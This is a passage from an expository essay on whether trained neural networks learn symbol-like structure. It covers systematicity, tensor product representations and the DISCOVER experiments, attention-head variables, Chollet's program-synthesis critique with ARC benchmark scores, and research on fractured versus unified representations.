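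### Why systematic thought seems to need parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn base their argument on systematicity. In their view, the thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John have the same parts in different positions, so a mind that can build one can build the other. They could also have argued from productivity, the ability in principle to understand endlessly long sentences, but many connectionists, the researchers who model the mind with neural networks, denied that people have it. Systematicity doesn't depend on that idealisation or on language. An animal without it might learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, yet be unable to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that few animals are like that.

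A network could also store John-as-lover and John-as-loved as two separate features, along lines Geoffrey Hinton had proposed. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that these features would be no more related to each other than either is to the feature "has a handle". A mind that worked this way might happen to have both, but the scheme doesn't explain why people who have one always have the other.

*Systematicity redux*, a later philosophical paper, states the resulting dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain why thought is systematic, it is not an adequate theory of the mind. If it explains this by implementing a language of thought, an internal code with its own syntax, it is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory. Both sides agreed that a network could implement a symbol system, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to this second option. In their view, the symbol system would then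 be the theory of the mind, and the network would be a description of its hardware.

The dilemma implies that, to the extent that today's networks behave systematically, their activations should contain reusable parts. But this is an inference from behaviour. Checking it requires specifying what a symbol structure would look like as a vector, then looking for one in a trained network.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

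Paul Smolensky had already supplied the specification. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, introduced the tensor product representation, and he developed it at length three years later in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Their tensor product f ⊗ r is a table in which the number in row i and column j is the i-th entry of f times the j-th entry of r. The tables for all the filler-role pairs are then added together. In the version that researchers now use to study trained networks, the encoding of a whole structure is

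E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b,

where W is a matrix that turns the summed table into a vector of the right length and b is a constant vector.

For the cat sentences, we can keep the two-dimensional word vectors that failed when we added them: cats = (2, 1), chase = (0, 3) and dogs = (1, −1). For the roles, we can use subject = (1, 0, 0), verb = (0, 1, 0) and object = (1, 0, 1). The role vectors have three entries because we can recover the words exactly only if no role vector is a linear combination of the others, and in two dimensions at most two vectors can meet that condition.

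```
cats ⊗ subject     chase ⊗ verb     dogs ⊗ object     cats chase dogs
   2  0  0           0  0  0           1  0  1            3  0  1
   1  0  0     +     0  3  0     +    -1  0 -1      =     0  3 -1

dogs ⊗ subject     chase ⊗ verb     cats ⊗ object     dogs chase cats
   1  0  0           0  0  0           2  0  2            3  0  2
  -1  0  0     +     0  3  0     +     1  0  1      =     0  3  1
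```

The two sentences now have different encodings. To find out who is doing the chasing, we need a vector u whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the other two. Here u = (1, 0, −1) works. Taking the dot product of u with each row of the summed table gives

cats chase dogs: (3 − 1, 0 + 1) = (2, 1) = cats

dogs chase cats: (3 − 2, 0 − 1) = (1, −1) = dogs

This operation is called unbinding. The same u recovers the subject of every sentence in this encoding, even a subject that has never appeared in that role before. This links "John loves the girl" to "the girl loves John", which Hinton's separate features did not do.

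W and b can stretch, rotate and shift the result until none of its numbers identifiably represents a word or a role. As long as W loses no information, a later layer can undo this by multiplying and adding. If there are more roles than dimensions, unbinding is only approximate, though it can still be accurate. According to Smolensky, the encoding degrades gradually as structures grow.

Philosophers disagreed about whether this met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the proposed models, including Smolensky's, explained systematicity without merely implementing a classical symbol system. Smolensky's proposal showed only what a network could represent. He suggested in 1990 that networks might one day learn such encodings, but thought the learning methods of the time were too weak.

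### Replacing an encoder with an equation

In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, reported that many kinds of trained networks learn implicit symbol structures. Their method, DISCOVER, replaces the part of a network that encodes the input with an explicit tensor product and checks whether the rest of the network still works.

Their simplest example is a network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes out the reversed list from that vector alone. They trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every test list correctly, so the vector must somehow contain both the letters and their order.

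The researchers then choose a set of fillers and roles, and train a second model that is just the tensor product formula. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for the same list. With 20 numbers per filler and 20 per role, the table has 400 entries, which W compresses to 64. Finally, they give the formula's vectors to the original decoder, which was not used to fit them. The approximation accuracy is the share of new lists for which the decoder writes the whole answer correctly.

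The fillers are simply the letters. The roles could be many things, so McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes. For the list Q M Z C they give:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
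| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

The bag-of-words scheme is the null hypothesis. It gives every letter the same role, so the encoding is an unordered sum. It inevitably did badly on the reversing networks, because reversing a list requires knowing its order. The poor performance of left-to-right roles is more informative, because they contain everything needed to reverse a list. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well as bidirectional ones, which reached at least 99.98 per cent in all ten copies.

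A good fit is far from automatic, because a tensor product is a very restrictive formula. With left-to-right roles, for instance, it requires that

E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z),

so changing the first letter from Q to V must shift the vector by the same amount whatever comes after it. Most ways of turning lists into vectors don't satisfy this. Extra parameters don't guarantee a good fit either. The neighbours scheme has 729 possible roles and the bidirectional scheme 21, but the bidirectional scheme fitted better every time.

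McCoy and colleagues repeated the analysis on four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. The first two networks were a multi-layer perceptron, which is a plain stack of layers, and a recurrent network, which reads one letter at a time. The third was a transformer, an easy case because it produces one vector per letter, so each vector need hold only a single filler and role. They therefore added a fourth network, a transformer whose decoder can read only the first vector, which must then hold the whole list. Bidirectional roles averaged 97.3 per cent when this fourth network reversed lists, and more than 99 per cent in the other eleven combinations of network and task.

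All three tasks require a network to encode order, so the result shows how networks encode it. It does not show that training favours structure when a network could do without it. When the researchers trained networks to sort lists alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, the bag-of-words scheme fitted them reasonably well.

### From lists of letters to a language model

Seven open language models gave similar results for the vector at a sentence's final full stop. A separate decoder reconstructed simple sentences perfectly, both from that vector and from a tensor product with subject, verb and object roles. For more varied sentences, however, word-order roles fitted better than syntactic ones. The researchers trained this decoder, so its success is weak evidence of what the language models themselves use.

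They therefore ran a larger experiment in which GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had to do its own reading. It had six tasks:

- working out expressions such as 7 + −6 * 3
- choosing the valid conclusion of a syllogism
- predicting the output of a short Python program
- putting a sentence into the passive
- changing a sentence from past to present tense
- turning a statement into a yes/no question

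McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the whole input with tensor products in all 25 layers, leaving only the vectors for the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged. The model then had to produce its answer from the tensor products.

The most successful scheme assumes that each token's vector encodes that token and all the tokens before it. Each role combines the position of the encoded token with the position of the token whose vector holds it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun within the verb", and the vector at "poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun within the object noun". Schemes in which each vector encodes only its own token did worse on all six tasks, which suggests that the model stores several filler-role pairs in one vector.

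With this scheme, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own on every task, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. The model's own accuracy was 76 per cent on syllogisms, 94 per cent on passives and above 96 per cent on the rest.

This is strong evidence about how the model encodes its input, but the researchers put a lot of structure into the roles. The scheme has 185 roles for arithmetic and 3,771 for Python. An arithmetic role records a number's position, whether it is negative, and which operators have come before it. The number of roles can't fully explain the scheme's success, because on syllogisms it beat word-order roles with fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956). On the three grammar tasks, however, word-order roles did almost as well.

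### Editing one part of a structure

If an activation vector really is a sum of filler-role pairs, one should be able to take out one pair and put in another. For the letter lists with left-to-right roles, the edit is

E(Q M Z) − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third) ≈ E(Q M U).

The researchers take the vectors they subtract and add from the fitted formula, not from running the network on the other list. The edit changes every number in the vector by a small, precise amount, so it doesn't depend on the third letter having its own place in the vector.

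McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, 100 times each, and the model gave the answer appropriate to the edited input 90.3 per cent of the time on average. Some edits changed a filler. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 to an 8 should move the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Other edits kept the words but changed their roles. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject made the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tense task, moving an adjective this way worked 98 per cent of the time, and moving a relative clause worked 95.8 per cent of the time.

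These edits alter the vectors of later tokens as well as that of the edited token. When the researchers edited only that token's vector, filler changes still worked almost as well, but role changes worked much less often. The model seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector and to spread information about structure across the sentence.

The edits could also have worked by changing a word's place in the sequence and not its grammatical role. To find out, McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that both move "popular" from fifth to eighth word:

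- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian".

If only word order mattered, the vector that makes the first change would also make the second. In sentences like these, with prepositional phrases, each vector worked at least 94 per cent of the time on its own kind of sentence and at most 7 per cent of the time on the other kind. With relative clauses, vectors worked on the other kind up to 61 per cent of the time. So the model's behaviour depends on grammatical roles and, in some constructions, also on word order.

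### Telling binding from a long list of concepts

None of the results so far rules out the scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to, in which cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are two unrelated concepts. DISCOVER could perfectly fit a network that worked this way. If every filler and every role gets its own dimension, the table has a separate cell for each combination, and W can assign any vector to each cell, so the formula would be a lookup table written in the form of a tensor product.

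McCoy and colleagues therefore hid some combinations from DISCOVER while fitting it. For example, the fitting data might include lists with C in other places and lists with other letters in third place, but none with C in third place. If the network builds "C in third place" from a reusable C and a reusable third place, the fitted formula should produce the right vector for that combination. If the network stores the combination as a separate concept, the rest of the data give no information about its vector.

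The baseline is the best score possible without any real binding. Suppose a six-letter list contains three hidden combinations. One could read off the three familiar letters and their places, and might know which three letters are left, but would have to guess which goes where. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange them, so the guess would be right a sixth of the time. With n hidden combinations the baseline is 1/n!, or 1 in 24 for four.

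The researchers checked the test on two networks whose encoders they had designed. One encoder used true tensor products, and the other used a random vector for every combination. DISCOVER fitted both networks almost perfectly on familiar combinations. On held-out combinations, it did well with the tensor-product encoder but failed completely with the random-vector one.

Trained networks mostly scored far above the baseline. Among the letter networks, the only exception was the transformer that interleaved lists. The full-stop vectors of all seven language models passed, except at the earliest layer in some models. GPT-OSS passed every task except arithmetic. In preliminary runs with two hidden combinations, where the baseline is 50 per cent, it scored only 43 per cent on arithmetic and at least 94 per cent on the other five tasks. Arithmetic has very few fillers, so hiding some of them may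 leave too little data to fit the formula. Another possibility is that the model encodes numbers differently, perhaps on curves like those researchers have found in other models.

This is the best evidence that networks have binding and not just a long list of concepts. But the researchers hid the combinations only from DISCOVER, and the networks were trained on them. The test therefore shows that networks encode familiar combinations systematically. It doesn't show that they can handle new ones, and they often can't.

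A study of a network trained on the board game Othello supports the same conclusion with a different method. Earlier work had found a linear direction in the network for the state of each square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe with a vector for each square, a vector for each colour and a matrix that binds the two. They recovered the separate linear probes from the new probe's parameters, which showed that the directions were combinations of shared parts. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the network uses those parts.

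### Variables in attention heads

DISCOVER describes the structure of a network's vectors, not the steps by which the network uses them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced such steps in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it puzzles of this kind:

```
moon   lamp   moon
rope   fish   rope
salt   door   ?
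```

The puzzle "salt, door, ___" follows the pattern ABA, so the answer is "salt". If the pattern were ABB, the answer would be "door". The words are random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The model solved 95 per cent of the puzzles. Psychologists have used the same two patterns to argue that seven-month-old infants process symbols.

Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. A head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its value matrix determines what information it takes from them. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* at the second "moon" attend to the first "moon" because the words match, but they mainly copy its position in the example. Their output means roughly "same as the first item" and is almost the same for "rope", so the heads have in effect replaced the word with the variable A.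 In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt attend to the last item of each completed example, where A appeared both times, and predict that A comes next. In the late layers, *retrieval heads* look up which word A stands for in the current example and copy it, a step programmers call dereferencing.

To check that the early heads carry a variable and not a word, the researchers compared pairs such as "moon lamp moon" and "lamp moon moon". The third word is the same in both, but it plays the role of A in one and B in the other. Copying a head's output from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer that fit the pattern of the prompt the output came from. Removing the most important heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers removed the least important heads in the same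 layers instead, they had to remove nearly all the model's heads to do comparable damage.

Each of these two tests used only 20 prompts, but the retrieval step is a clear case of binding, because the model links a variable to a different word in every prompt and then uses that link to answer. The variables aren't perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two types of head retain some trace of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might be why language models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

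#### Where the variables come from

The mechanism might depend on the design of transformers, whose heads compare tokens and copy information between them. Li and Webb (2026) tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on similar puzzles with one example each. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types. These transformers instead applied the rule by rotating the vectors of the last two words, layer by layer, until the right word lay in the subspace that determines the network's output.

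To measure how abstract the rule was, the researchers took the average difference between the third-word activations for ABA and ABB puzzles, added it to the activations for a new puzzle, and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. With a vocabulary of 50 words it never switched, with 100 words it switched 5 per cent of the time, and with 500 or more it almost always switched. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate for the 100-word vocabulary from 5 to 95 per cent. The architecture mattered much less. Even a multi-layer perceptron, which has no attention heads, switched every time, though it took about twice as many training steps to learn the task.

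The paper concludes that diverse data, not the architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. Varied data do seem important, but "symbolic" overstates what this measure detects. With two rules, the network needs only one two-valued variable, and it could switch between them perfectly by keeping that variable in a separate direction. A factored representation would do that without binding any word to a role.

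Their second task tests binding more directly. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network must answer "tall". The names and attributes are arbitrary tokens, paired differently each time. Earlier research found that language models solve such problems by adding the same identifier to the vectors of a name and its attribute. The model can then look up Bob's identifier and find the attribute that shares it. Li and Webb found signs of this in both transformers and multi-layer perceptrons, and when the vocabulary was large, editing the identifiers changed the answer every time. How a multi-layer perceptron implements the mechanism is still unknown.

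### Roles that someone has to choose

The main weakness of the evidence from DISCOVER is that a person has to propose the roles. A good fit then shows that the proposed scheme contains all the information the network needs, but the scheme may contain more than the network does. For example, a bidirectional scheme can fit a network that tracks only left-to-right positions, because the fitted model can ignore the right-to-left positions. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they aimed to show that some tensor product fits, not to identify which one. A good fit also can't single out tensor products among related proposals, since all the main ones are special cases of the same formula. The scheme Ax + By for ordered pairs is another special case, with W made up of A and B side by side.

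The evidence also covers only part of what linguists mean by syntax. Tensor products can in principle represent nesting by using whole structures as fillers, but McCoy and colleagues used only single words and symbols as fillers, with a fixed list of roles. In their two-clause sentences, "subject of the first clause" and "subject of the second clause" are separate roles with unrelated labels. The tests show that any noun can fill either role, but not that the network treats the two as the same role in different clauses. The network may therefore represent roles as separate items with nothing in common, a possibility that the hidden-combination test ruled out for words.

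A short conventional program could perform all the tasks perfectly. Much of ordinary language isn't like that, because it mixes rules with idioms, exceptions and matters of degree. Even on these tasks, the fits and edits are somewhat short of perfect, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks only approximate symbol systems.

Ordinary networks contain no step that computes a tensor product, and nobody has shown how GPT-OSS builds the structures that DISCOVER finds in it. The heads that Yang and colleagues found suggest how a transformer might use variables, but only in one kind of puzzle. McCoy and colleagues studied only finished models, so their results don't show when in training these structures appear, or whether gradient descent would still find them if an easier solution fitted the data.

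## The case that gradient descent finds neither programs nor clean structure

Sceptics doubt, on two different grounds, that gradient descent finds the kind of order described by the manifold and symbol views. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles for testing machine reasoning, accepts that networks learn smooth surfaces but sees this as a limitation, because he thinks that reasoning needs discrete programs and that gradient descent doesn't find them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can give perfect outputs while its internals are disorganised, with neither clean surfaces nor reusable parts.

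### Prototypes and programs

To abstract is to ignore some details so that one piece of knowledge covers many cases. *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI* (Chollet, 2023) describes two ways to do this. In prototype-centred abstraction, a system stores typical examples and a measure of distance, and treats a new case like the examples nearest to it, as a face detector can. In program-centred abstraction, a system stores a series of operations with slots for the inputs, such as a procedure for sorting a list. Two problems are then analogous if the same operations, connected in the same way, solve both, even if their data look different.

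Chollet illustrates the difference with addition. A learner could memorise that 2 + 2 is 4, then organise many such facts into a table for "2 plus x". In his example, the table wrongly gives 7 for 2 + 3, and nothing in the other entries prevents the mistake. His program for addition works on binary digits instead. One operation ("exclusive or") adds each column without carrying. Another ("and") finds the columns that produce a carry, and the carries move one place to the left. The program repeats this until no carries remain. For 2 + 3 it takes two rounds:

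```
                 sum so far    carries still to add
start               010               011
after round 1       001               100
after round 2       101               000
```

The answer, 101, is binary for 5. The same few operations give the right answer for numbers of any length, including numbers unlike any the programmer tried.

Chollet places language models on the prototype side. Attention pulls together vectors that are already close to each other, and each layer's vectors are roughly blends of the previous layer's. The resulting space is "continuous and interpolative, by construction", and the model generalises by finding points between those it has learned. This requires training examples that densely cover the problem. Searching through possible programs can work with two or three examples, but the number of candidates grows very quickly as programs get longer.

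Chollet also argued from the behaviour of language models. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) reported that the models could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, but only for shifts that are common online. They compare a trained network to a database of small programs, from which a prompt retrieves the closest match. Because the network can't store every program separately, training forces it to build some from pieces of others, which gives it a limited ability to generalise.

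The argument from construction proves less than it seems to. With a and b each equal to 0 or 1, a few ordinary units can compute both operations in Chollet's program:

and(a, b) = max(0, a + b − 1)

exclusive or(a, b) = max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

If both inputs are 1, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 2 − 2 = 0, as they should. A deep enough stack of these units can add any two numbers up to a fixed length exactly, even though every step is continuous. A network can therefore represent this program, so the stronger version of Chollet's argument is about whether training finds it. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, and a partly built program may perform no better than none. Some functions that very short programs can compute, such as whether a long list of bits contains an odd number of ones, are known to be hard to learn this way.

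### Deep learning as a search for programs

Many researchers who study the internals of networks hold nearly the opposite view. They think deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that reproduces given examples. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff formalised in the 1960s. It includes every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full. These researchers think gradient descent reaches similar solutions with a feasible amount of computation, though by very different means.

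The best-known evidence is grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later answers unseen ones correctly. Networks trained on modular addition make this change around the time they form a trigonometric procedure that works for every pair of numbers. The memorised answers already fitted the training data almost perfectly, so something in the training process other than a better fit must have favoured the procedure.

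In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections in a larger network, the image classifier InceptionV1. They found a car detector that combines the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which themselves combine simpler detectors for edges and curves. The network uses the same edge detectors for faces and buildings, as a programmer would reuse subroutines in a large program.

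A more general argument is that networks learn from too few examples to rely on closeness alone. If interpolation needed ten samples along each dimension, a 100-dimensional input would need 10¹⁰⁰ samples. Networks learn from far fewer, so they must also exploit some other structure. But that structure could be a low-dimensional surface on which the real data lie, which would be consistent with Chollet's account.

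Proponents of the program-synthesis view present it as a hypothesis and admit that it has large gaps. Their examples show that networks can learn compositional procedures, but not that they usually do, and nobody has shown that training consistently favors simple ones. It is also unclear how gradient descent, which takes small local steps through a continuous space of weights, could search a vast, discrete space of programs. The word "program" also has no agreed meaning for networks, because they have no built-in instructions or subroutines.

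The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest, since Knoop and Chollet also describe a trained network as a store of programs that share pieces. The two sides disagree about how general those programs are and whether a network can produce a new one for a new problem.

### The predictions and the scores

The ARC benchmarks test that ability. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions. In 2024, Knoop and Chollet wrote that a language model cannot adapt to "the slightest amount of novelty", called this a limitation of all deep learning, and argued that progress would require discrete program search.

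At the time, the best language models scored 21 per cent on the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of the following year scored 24 per cent on the second version. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1 per cent on the third version when the organisers analysed their games. The last column below comes from *Results*, the score table of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks.

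| Benchmark | Earlier score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21% (2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | below 1% (2026) | 100% |

The test conditions differ, but scores within the competition rose nearly as steeply. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 went from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026.

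The unqualified claim about novelty was therefore wrong. Part of the rise may have come from developers since training their models on many similar puzzles, which made the tasks familiar. But if "familiar" covers unseen games with unstated rules, the original claim has little content left.

The claim about program search has held up better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses several copies of an open language model to write and test candidate programs for each grid puzzle. Another agent then inspects and revises the results. For the games, the agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and no weights change in response to the test games. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 75.56 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

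This is close to Chollet's 2023 proposal to use a network's intuition to guide a search through programs. Search alone does far worse. Case and Danger built a program searcher with no neural network, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, and it scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

### Programs on the page

High scores are weak evidence about a network's internal format, and weaker still when the model reasons in writing. To add two long numbers in writing, a model only has to add two digits and a carry, one column at a time. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, few enough to memorise. A model that writes down each digit and carry, and keeps its place, could add numbers of any length with a lookup table. Each written token is also discrete, one item from a fixed list, so choosing it discards any small errors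 in the activations behind it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the highest reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7 per cent when the setup carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6 per cent when it also preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The model turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play.

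An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown a similar gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled when the company retained its reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses long histories. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup.

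Neither comparison changed the weights, so the gain came from what the model could carry over from its own earlier work. At least part of the program was therefore outside any single pass through the network. The network still had to come up with the rules, and retrieving stored answers seems a poor explanation for that. But we can't tell from the scores whether it used smooth surfaces, symbol structures or a large collection of special cases.

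### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues found two networks that behave almost identically but differ completely inside. The example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, each generated by a small network. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents, and the software randomly altered the parents' networks to make the next generation. The networks started small and occasionally gained units and connections. Visitors had no set target and followed whatever looked interesting. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

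Each network takes the coordinates x and y of a pixel, along with its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Researchers can also map any hidden unit by colouring each pixel according to how active the unit is there. Nobody can make such a complete map of a large language model, because the range of possible inputs is enormous.

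Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network as an ordinary layered network that computes the same thing, then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce pictures that look the same, but the maps of their hidden units look different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Particular units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained copy, the maps are an irregular, finely detailed patchwork, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the output layer.

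The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, without disturbing the rest of the face. In the copy, every weight they varied distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The researchers chose the published examples to show each network at its best, but they also released the full set.

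Kumar and colleagues say the copy has a *fractured entangled representation*. Fractured means that separate mechanisms do what one could have done, such as drawing the left and right sides of the same face, and entangled means that changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. Their ideal is a *unified factored representation*, in which each regularity appears once and independent features are represented separately. This is stricter than the factoring described earlier, since a network could keep its attributes in separate subspaces and still compute the same thing twice. It is still weaker than syntax because it doesn't require roles or binding.

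Kumar and colleagues checked whether the copy has the same tidy features spread across many units, where looking at one unit at a time would miss them. They found the main directions of variation in the activations, and they also changed all the weights together in random directions. The copy still looked disorderly, and the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways.

They think the order of discovery explains much of the difference. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a face, and later features built on it. Gradient descent instead fit the finished picture more or less directly.

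### A thin basis for a large claim

One objection is that a tiny network that draws one picture tells us little about large models. The copy's training data covered the whole picture, so it never had to fill in a missing half or draw a second skull, and encoding symmetry once would not have improved its score. The same disorder appeared in copies of two other Picbreeder images and in networks with more standard units, but those networks were also tiny and drew only one picture each.

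Kumar and colleagues concede much of this. They say that a network trained on many skulls might eventually learn that skulls are symmetric, and that the design of modern models may already help. But they reply that data will always be scarce at the frontier of knowledge, where good representations would be most useful.

They also look for symptoms in language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 got such sums right. In April 2025, GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. These examples are suggestive, but so few trials can't show whether a model has two mechanisms for one task or a single mechanism that fails on unusual inputs.

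Evidence from inside networks is better but mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite work suggesting that a network trained on Othello moves updates its representation of the board with many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares. Yet Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg found that such a network encodes the board by combining shared vectors for squares and colours. A network may therefore represent its subject in an orderly way and still compute with many special-case rules. The hidden-combination tests by McCoy and colleagues also count against extensive fracturing, at least for words in familiar positions.

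*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of Kumar's co-authors, treats the curves for counts and weekdays in language models as a sign that the models represent those topics well. It also cites a finding that GPT-5's instruction-following performance dropped by 18.3 per cent when researchers changed prompts without changing their meaning. It suggests that models may represent well-covered topics cleanly and sparsely covered ones badly.

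### Rewarding regular activations

If gradient descent can't find clean representations, changing what it minimises shouldn't help. Sheppard and colleagues tried this by adding a second network, which they call a *unified factored organizer*. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow bottleneck and then tries to reconstruct it. Its input is the main network's activations, and the main network minimises

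L = L_task + λ × (average squared error of the reconstruction),

where L_task is the ordinary error and λ sets the strength of the extra pressure. The main network therefore does better if its activations follow patterns simple enough to survive the bottleneck. It can't cheat by shrinking its activations, because the researchers rescale them first. They also update the autoencoder only on the activations it already reconstructs best, so that it doesn't learn to accommodate the irregular ones.

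They first trained networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly. In the successful runs, the hidden units' maps were more symmetric and followed the butterfly's shape more closely than those of an ordinary network. But the results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

The second experiment measured generalisation. Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where x/y is the number z, from 0 to 96, for which z times y leaves the same remainder as x when divided by 97. For example, 5/2 = 51, because 51 × 2 = 102 = 97 + 5. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems, and the network saw half of them. An ordinary run fitted these in under 1,000 steps, and then got almost none of the others right for tens of thousands more. The researchers recorded when each run reached 99 per cent on the unseen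 half. All the runs in this table used weight decay, a standard technique that keeps shrinking the weights during training:

| Training | Median steps to generalise | Runs that generalised | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 98,000 | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| With the organizer | 8,000 | 8 of 8 | 12.25 |
| With an autoencoder updated on all activations | 38,000 | 8 of 8 | 2.58 |
| With a random autoencoder that never learns | none within the limit | 1 of 8 | none |

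These rows show the fastest version, which makes the pattern of attention across problems more regular. The other three versions gave speed-ups of about 2 to 7.5 times. Without weight decay, the fastest version cut the median from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, though two of its eight runs didn't generalise within 4 million steps.

The gain in computing time is smaller than the gain in steps, because the autoencoder also needs training. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the organizer by trial and error, but they chose the weight decay to make the baseline generalise reliably at around 100,000 steps rather than as early as possible. The link between clean representations and generalisation is also less direct than it looks. There were no unseen problems on which to test the butterfly networks, and although activations in the division networks became easier to compress, the extra loss directly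 rewards compressibility.

Even so, the results point mostly to the objective, not gradient descent, as the source of the problem. Gradient descent trained all these networks, and the eight ordinary runs without weight decay all generalised eventually. The usual loss measures only how well a network fits its training data, so it doesn't distinguish a regular solution from an irregular one. Sheppard and colleagues call it "underspecified". In an older experiment, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce its images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. So a fixed target seems to cause trouble even without gradient descent, but the organizer results suggest that adding a term to the loss can help while keeping the target.

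With only the ordinary loss, gradient descent reached the irregular solutions first, so its inductive bias is still partly responsible. The results also don't answer Chollet, because the autoencoder in the division experiment has a bottleneck of only two numbers. This rewards patterns that vary in only a few ways, as points on a smooth surface do, and a network could produce such patterns without learning any reusable roles.

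## Views on which both descriptions are true

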